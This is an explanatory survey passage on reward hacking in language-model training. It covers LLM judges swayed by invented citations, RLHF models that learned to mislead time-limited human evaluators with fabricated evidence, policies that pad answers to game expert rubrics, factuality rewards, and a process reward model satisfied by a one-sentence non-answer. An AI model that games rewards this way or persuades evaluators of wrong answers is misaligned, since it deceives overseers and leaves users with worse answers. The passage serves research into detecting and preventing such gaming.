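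The warning told the judge in advance that academic-looking references might influence it. Asking a judge to review its own verdict afterwards helped less. Claude corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes that way, compared with 62 with the warning. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its original verdict unbiased. A warning is easy to add, but the developer has to know which trick to warn about.

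Other tests show that adding references does not always help. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a failed attempt to raise the scores of whole answers by adding genuine references, first at the end and then throughout the text. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, often lowered the score because it found the references unnecessary. The difference may be that Yin's invented sources supported the disputed claim itself, while these references covered only the general subject.

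Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Every model rejected true claims more often when they came with a fabricated citation, and error rates rose by between 3 and 22 percentage points. With false claims, three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, made fewer mistakes when a fake citation was present, and three made more. So some models seem to treat a citation as a warning sign and others as an endorsement. Khurana and colleagues drew half the citations from a different field than the claim, which may have made those citations look suspicious.

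The prestige of the journal named in a reference hardly affected the reward models' scores, so citing a famous journal earns little extra credit, whether the reference is real or invented. In search, by contrast, a link from an important site has always been worth more than one from an obscure site.

Labels can influence judges much as references do. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers labelled as a language model's or of unknown origin lower still. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. The experimenters swapped the labels between answers, so the text could not have caused these preferences. The expert label took only one word, while a publisher who invents an author has to produce a portrait and a biography.

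A confident tone had little effect on the newer judges in Yin's test, although surveys such as the one by Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the features that win human approval. But the test used questions with well-known answers, and a judge that can already answer a question doesn't need to rely on tone. The result may not hold for questions near the limit of what a judge can answer, where a sign of expertise would be most useful.

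### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Real references can also mislead. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI researchers described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, cited pages in its answers, and learned from people's comparisons of those answers. They warned that a sufficiently capable model would select sources that people find convincing even when those sources do not fairly represent the evidence. Checking that each source exists and contains the quoted words would not catch this.

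Three years later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that it had happened. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual kind of post-training with a reward model. They used models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument, or ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

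After training, evaluators approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely improved. They also accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
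| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues compared the model's arguments from before and after training. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's looked like proper statistics and quotations, while the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical. The trained model also cherry-picked passages and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' output as before, so they had not become careless.

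This experiment is the clearest published case of training on human approval making errors more persuasive, but a later team has raised serious doubts about it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code when they set out to build on it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reading task cut the stories so short that, in 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, because the reward model had no basis for scoring correctness and the policy usually lacked the necessary text.

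Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the two reward models for the reading task. They gave the policy and the reward model the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent (guessing would give 50). When they restored the original cuts to the text but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in their rerun of the original setup.

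The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, for which the cuts affected about a third of the problems. So the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The claim that ordinary training produces such models has lost most of its support. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often lack the full text too. That fairly describes a rater who has a few minutes to judge a specialist's answer, but it does not explain why the policy should be unable to read the story it is asked about.

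The two versions of the experiment fit Kleinberg and Raghavan's account of the student who can study or cheat. When the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the policy could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. When both had access to the story, giving the right answer also raised the score, and the policy learned to do that.

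## Expert-written checklists as rewards

The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task could not identify a correct answer because it had no access to the story. An LLM judge has a similar problem when it lacks the medical knowledge to grade a medical answer. A rubric supplies some of the missing knowledge, because an expert has decided what a good answer to the question should contain.

Developers turned to rubrics because many professional questions have no single answer to check. In mathematics they can compare a final answer with the known one, and in programming they can run tests, but a patient's question or a client's question to a lawyer may have several acceptable answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give two further reasons. Unlike an ordinary reward model's single score, a rubric lets people see why a reply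 received its score and lets developers choose which qualities earn points.

### How a longer answer gains points

In the simplest form, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is the number of points a criterion is worth, and s is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks why their mother feels dizzy when she stands up after taking her blood pressure tablets, and a physician writes five criteria for judging the answer.

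| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against stopping the tablets without asking a doctor | 7 | Met | Met |
| Explains that the tablets can lower blood pressure on standing | 5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests standing up slowly | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 6 | Unmet | Met |
| Mentions drinking enough fluids | 3 | Unmet | Met |
| Total | 25 | 16 (64%) | 25 (100%) |

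The long answer deserves some of its lead, since the urgent symptoms matter. But suppose it also recommends taking the tablets with grapefruit juice, which can make some of them dangerously strong. It still scores 100 percent, because no criterion covers that mistake. If the physician adds a 5-point penalty for harmful advice, the long answer drops to 80 percent and still wins. The short answer scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 9 points and the judge notices the mistake.

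When a panel of clinicians answered the questions in *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI models on women's health, their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. Part of a clinician's skill is deciding what a particular patient doesn't need to hear, and a checklist of things to mention doesn't reward that.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A conversation's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, including negative ones, divided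 by the total positive points available. Strength on one criterion can therefore make up for failure on another. Google's raters are not supposed to allow this when a page is untrustworthy.

HealthBench is still a standard test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists it and the newer HealthBench Professional among the evaluations the company uses to measure progress in health. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. Researchers also use HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original test.

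*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the South Korean company NAVER, shows how far rubric training can raise these scores. The team started with Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and trained it partly with rubrics.

| Model, reasoning before it answers | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | Specialist board questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, before training | 23.8 | 42.0 | 79.5% |
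| KMed-31B, after training | 51.5 | 59.2 | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 85.1% |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B scored higher than every general-purpose model in the comparison, including much larger commercial ones, but its scores on four multiple-choice medical exams changed by less than 0.3 points. The training apparently taught it to answer in the way physicians' criteria reward, but not much more medicine. Some of the HealthBench gain is a real improvement, because the team trained the model to ask for missing information and question mistaken assumptions, which multiple-choice exams don't measure.

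Length may explain some of this. The NAVER team notes that longer responses tend to meet more criteria, and the scores above are not adjusted for length. HealthBench Professional comes with a length adjustment, which *InclusionMed* (2026) applied in its comparison of models in November. In ConRub-Med, an earlier project that the NAVER team cites, rubric training raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its accuracy on a difficult medical exam from 22.4 to 17.6 percent.

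Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but they write few of the rubrics that developers train models on, because expert time is expensive. The NAVER team had another language model, Kimi K3, write most of its training rubrics. RubricHub, a large public collection of criteria that several experiments below used, is also AI-generated.

### A cheap training judge and a panel of three

A policy can gain undeserved points in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply does not meet, or the reply may meet every criterion and still be a poor answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the training-data supplier Scale AI, separated the two.

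They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and often wrong. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

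Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = points for new credits that all three panel judges reject / points for all new credits

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
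| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credits were ones that no panel judge would have given. The true rate of undeserved credit may be higher, because this count excluded any credit that even one panel judge would have given. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

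The rate could also rise simply because real improvement had run out, so the judge's mistakes made up a larger share of the new gains. But HealthBench provides separate evidence that quality fell. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score climbed from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 percent by step 450, although the training judge's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that.

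Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical experts, who had marked individual criteria as met or unmet on a different set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, was only about four points worse than the others on ordinary answers but far easier to exploit, so a test on a fixed set of answers would have given a developer little warning.

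### Three kinds of judging error

The researchers collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected and had language models sort them by cause. The errors fell into three groups of similar size, shown here with examples based on the question about blood pressure tablets.

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 percent). The criterion requires advice to stand up slowly and to sit down if dizzy. The reply contains only the first, and the judge marks the whole criterion met.
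- Treating something implied as if the reply had stated it (34.6 percent). The criterion requires a warning against stopping the tablets. The reply recommends following the doctor's instructions, and the judge infers the warning.
- Imprecise matching (29.4 percent). The criterion requires an explanation of why blood pressure falls on standing. The reply discusses dizziness and blood pressure in general, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right.

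GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, so a policy can still learn to exploit them.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when comparing the answers without the rubrics. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

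| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Those criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share it met of those against errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

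This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways an answer could go wrong. As answers met more of the criteria that reward mentioning something, they contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria the answers met, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims.

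Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without rubrics to score conciseness, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the original model's style, and different ones might have produced a smaller gap. No physicians compared the answers. The researchers also did not train a policy on rubrics with heavier penalties, so the role of the 90 percent remains a well-supported guess.

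The conflict was milder in the same comparison on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5 percent of the weight is for penalizing errors and unwanted content. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the AI-written rubrics. Its answers also lengthened less on those questions, so the physicians' penalties may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

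### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives a policy a stable target, particularly when generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across thousands of questions. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn those points every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed removing a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair.

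Randomly dropping criteria leaves the average direction of training roughly unchanged but makes advantages that rest on few criteria less reliable. Suppose one reply leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. Both have the same average advantage, but with random dropping the first reply's advantage has ten times the variance of the second's. Training therefore moves more slowly towards tricks that satisfy a single criterion.

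The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Ordinary training, best | Ordinary training, late average | Half the criteria dropped, best | Half the criteria dropped, late average |
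|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science questions) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropout. Finding that point normally takes a strong judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

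Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to find when the panel's score peaks. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50 percent, and it improved the results further. The opposite approach gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's replies, which may be the ones the policy is learning to game. It reduced the late average on HealthBench Hard to 27.0.

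### Attacking the rubric before training

Random dropping can't penalise a mistake that no criterion covers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find such gaps before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

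In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the capital, so the answer scored full marks until a revision added a check for location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the strongest competing method and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one of the three policies, a competing method scored slightly higher before the test corrected for length and formatting, but lower afterward.

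These tests measured general abilities such as mathematics, programming and chat. In a specialist field, the method depends on the confirming judge being able to recognise the defect. If the judge would miss an error during training, it could miss it here too.

### Credit for content that is missing

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses the judge's tendency to credit a reply for things it does not contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the points.

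One test of this problem used 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything in them that satisfied the criterion, yet GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited replies, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit to 93.1 percent and GPT-5.4-mini to 95.0 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between the two kinds of deletion was only 11.1 percentage points.

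MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing.

Compared with ordinary rubric training, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. It raised the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. But much of the PubMedQA gain was possible without MetaRubric. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.0 percent with ordinary rubric training, 76.6 with a different training algorithm and the same rubric, and 76.8 with MetaRubric. Fan and Yoon ran each setting only once, so the 0.2-point difference isn't meaningful.

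### Public guidelines and hidden checklists

Publishers can read Google's rater guidelines and work through them as a checklist, but a policy in training normally receives only its scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics into the original model's prompt, its score by the panel's grading rose from 25 to 75 percent with no training. Training with the weak judge, without the rubrics in the prompt, never raised the score above 38 percent. The model could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but without them its prompt didn't specify which items their author had chosen.

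A policy without access to the checklist can still raise its expected score by mentioning everything that might be on it. Each extra statement might match a criterion and, when few criteria carry penalties, is unlikely to lower the score. Hiding the checklist therefore doesn't stop the gaming, and hiding it may be one reason the answers grew so long.

Google's guidelines apply the same general standards to every page, so a publisher can add a reviewer's credit to every article. A criterion written for one question is harder to meet with a general trick. To earn the points for one RubricHub criterion honestly, a model has to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. During Mahmoud and colleagues' training, the share of such specific criteria that the policy met rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 34.9 for safety disclaimers, which a model can attach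 to almost any medical answer.

Even a specific criterion covers only the fact its author thought of. An answer can state the plasma fact correctly and make false claims around it. Criteria that require the judge to check whether an answer's claims are true carried just 3.6 percent of the weight.

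## Scoring truthfulness by checking claims

A developer can extract the claims in a text and check each one against evidence, instead of listing in advance what a good answer should contain. A publisher can copy an expert's tone or invent an expert's name, but being consistently right without knowing the subject is much harder.

In 2015, Google researchers tried scoring websites by checking their claims, and AI developers now use this method to train models. If Kleinberg and Raghavan are right that people raise a score in whatever way takes the least effort, checking claims should make texts more accurate, but people should then game whatever the check leaves out.

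### How Knowledge-Based Trust estimated accuracy

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines a website's accuracy as the probability that a fact it gives is correct. Its four-step method does not use links or visitor numbers.

1. Extract facts. Sixteen programs turn web pages into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A program might look for the pattern "A, the president of B" and infer that A is a citizen of B, which fails if B is a company.
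2. Work out what each page really contains. The programs make far more mistakes than the pages do, so a method that trusted every extraction would blame honest sites for the programs' errors.
3. Work out which value is true, by letting pages vote. Pages from more accurate sites get more weight.
4. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability that its facts are true, then repeat from step 2 with the new figures.

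In step 2, each program votes on whether a page contains a given triple:

vote if the program found the triple = log(R / Q)

vote if it did not = log((1 − R) / (1 − Q))

R is the chance that the program finds a triple that is on the page, and Q is the chance that it reports one that isn't. If a program rarely misses a triple, its failure to find one is therefore strong evidence that the triple isn't on the page.

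Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages. Four give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality produce 12 extractions for each country, so a simple count is tied. But on one of the two pages that give it as Kenyan, only a poor program reports "USA". Three better programs that didn't report it contribute votes of −4.6, −0.7 and −4.5, which outweigh the poor program's 0.4, so the method concludes that the page never gave his nationality as American.

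With the extraction errors removed, four pages support the USA and two support Kenya. In step 3, a page from a site with accuracy A adds log(nA / (1 − A)) to the score of the value it gives, where n is the number of possible wrong values. If A is 0.6 and n is 10, each page adds 2.7. The USA therefore scores 10.8, a probability of 99.5 percent, and Kenya scores 5.4, a probability of 0.4 percent.

The calculation treats the pages as independent. If three more pages repeated the Kenyan claim, it would lead five votes to four and its probability would rise to about 94 percent. Anyone who owned a link farm would already have enough pages to do this. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that some sites copy from others, and that nobody had found a way to detect copying across billions of pages. They could partly compensate by basing each site's starting accuracy on how well it agreed with Freebase,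 a public database of facts.

### The comparison with PageRank

The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. They could score 119 million pages (about 6 percent) and 5.6 million websites (about 22 percent). Each of the others yielded fewer than five triples that the method classified as correctly extracted.

Among 2,000 random websites, the accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Links measured these sites' popularity, as Page and Brin intended, but popularity was a poor guide to accuracy.

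To check the high scores, the researchers examined by hand ten triples from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is promising for specialist sites that few people link to, which TrustRank also tended to miss.

Of the other 15 sites, 12 had too few non-trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site whose triples mostly recorded that the films were in Hindi. Two had facts unrelated to the site's subject, and two had extraction errors, with one site having two of these problems. No publisher was trying to game the score, since it was not in use. But a publisher who wanted a high score could have listed thousands of obvious facts, because the method didn't penalise sites that contained little of interest.

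Triples also capture only a small part of expertise. They can record a drug's manufacturer, but not whether a doctor was right to prescribe the drug to a particular patient.

### Whether Google used it

A Google spokesperson told Communications of the ACM's *True or False?* that the work was research and that Google had no specific plans to use it in products. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015) quotes John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, as saying that March that Google was not using it to rank pages.

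Google's later statements also suggest that it continued to rely on outward signs. In a white paper on disinformation, Google (2019) wrote that its ranking system uses signs of expertise, authority and trustworthiness, and does not identify whether content is accurate. It added that much of what people publish can't be objectively verified because it lacks context or rests on disputed data.

Google's staff have not always been this clear. In autumn 2019, Danny Sullivan wrote that machines can't tell whether content is accurate. About a month later, his colleague Gary Illyes was asked at a conference whether accuracy was a ranking factor, and he said it was for topics that affect people's health or money. According to one listener's notes, Illyes explained that Google goes to great lengths to find reputable sources. That is compatible with what Sullivan wrote, although Search Engine Roundtable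 presented the two answers as a disagreement.

Google checks claims in one part of its results, the short answer in large type above a featured snippet (an extract from a page, shown at the top). In 2022 it announced that its language model, MUM, would check whether other high-quality sources agree with this answer, even if they use different words. In Google's example, the answer is that sunlight takes eight and a third minutes to reach Earth.

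This is a safer way to use agreement than counting every page, because a publisher can't outnumber the high-quality sources by creating more pages. But Google must first decide which sources are high-quality, so the check depends on the reputation signals that Dong and colleagues were trying to avoid. By 2024, Sullivan was saying that there was no simple yes or no answer to whether Google verifies accuracy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024).

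### Why grading without a penalty rewards guessing

For a language model, the problem begins with what developers count as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has barely seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

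Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

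A guess also has to be specific to score a point. "September 30" might get one where "sometime in autumn" would not, so this kind of grading encourages the precise detail that readers associate with knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to rescore the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for false statements would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Their solution is to state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, then

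expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The result is positive only if p is greater than t. A model that is 60 percent sure should answer in the first row of this table and decline in the other two.

| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The penalty works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is right 60 percent of the time when it seems 95 percent sure will keep guessing and lose points. The argument also doesn't show how many of today's false answers come from grading. But its logic is hard to dispute, and it applies to rewards as well as benchmarks.

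### Rewards for supported claims

A long reply is harder to grade than the answer to a short question because it may contain dozens of claims and have no answer key. VeriScore automatically checks such replies. It uses a language model to split the reply into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each, and uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had to speed it up first, from about two minutes per reply to less than five seconds. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 questions with this formula:

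reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the reply beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the reply and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality as judged by the original model. The researchers set λ and μ to control how much detail and relevance count.

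The precision term contains a threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. Adding a claim raises the expected value of F / (T + 1) only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current value. A claim with a 60 percent chance would therefore lower the expected score of a reply with 15 supported claims out of 20, which scores 0.71, but raise that of a reply with 5 out of 20, which scores 0.24. A claim that is almost certain to be supported nearly always raises the score, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

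In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer and that few details of his work were available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

### What happened as the researchers changed the reward

Chen and colleagues trained the same model with different parts of the reward switched on. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's replies were better than the original model's. The results are averages over six sets of questions.

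| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
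| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut the number of unsupported claims by more than half but made the replies less useful. Adding a reward for detail improved both quantities that VeriScore measured but made the replies even worse. The researchers found that the model was padding its replies with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When they also rewarded relevance, most of the gain in precision remained and the win rate rose above 50 percent, although the padding returned if they gave detail a high weight.

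This is good evidence for the prediction because only the reward changed between runs. The gaming shifted to relevance when the reward didn't check for it, and adding a relevance check reduced the gaming.

The evidence that models gain by saying less is weaker. Chen and colleagues warn that a model can reach perfect precision by stating a single fact, and report that training on factuality alone can produce much shorter replies. But in the precision-only run, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason, because it lowers the score of a reply with one true claim to 0.5, but that of a reply with 50 true claims only to 0.98.

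An earlier stage of the project did reduce supported claims, from 23.5 to 17.5 per reply. The researchers had the original model write ten replies to each question, then fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but picking the most precise reply tends to favour short ones, since a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

The model trained on precision and relevance does better on these measures, although about a third of its claims still lack support. No person checked the replies, because that costs around $4 per reply. The researchers used different language models for training and for the final evaluation, but both relied on VeriScore, so the gains could partly reflect its biases. *Core (2024)* raised a related concern that a model could reach high precision by stating obvious facts or repeating whatever is most likely to be true.

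"Supported" also means supported by web pages that Google found, so a false claim could pass if enough publishers have repeated it, especially on subjects that reliable sites have not covered. The check would be more useful against invented references, such as those that may have appeared in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, as long as a failed search counts against the claim.

Training on other checkable tasks does not seem to make models more truthful. Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, mostly on mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7 percent, compared with 55.0 for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training. QwQ 32B had 38.3 percent, compared with 51.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that factual accuracy fell because the training did not reward it. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so the evidence is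 only suggestive.

### Scoring each step of a solution

Reasoning can go wrong even when every fact in it is right. A process reward model is meant to catch this by scoring each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. The only reward came from a process reward model. They tried two such models and compared the reward from each with the number of problems the policy solved.

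| Process reward model | How it scores a whole solution | Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | By the last step, as an estimate of the chance of success | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | By its lowest-scoring step | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen reward model, the policy learned to stop after one sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no mathematical error, so its lowest-scoring step got a perfect score. The reward checked for mistakes but not whether the policy had solved the problem.

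The policy trained with the Skywork reward model wrote elaborate solutions that were usually wrong. To measure how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so about 43 percent of the gain had come from wording. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing had lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary solutions would probably have concluded that it ignored style.

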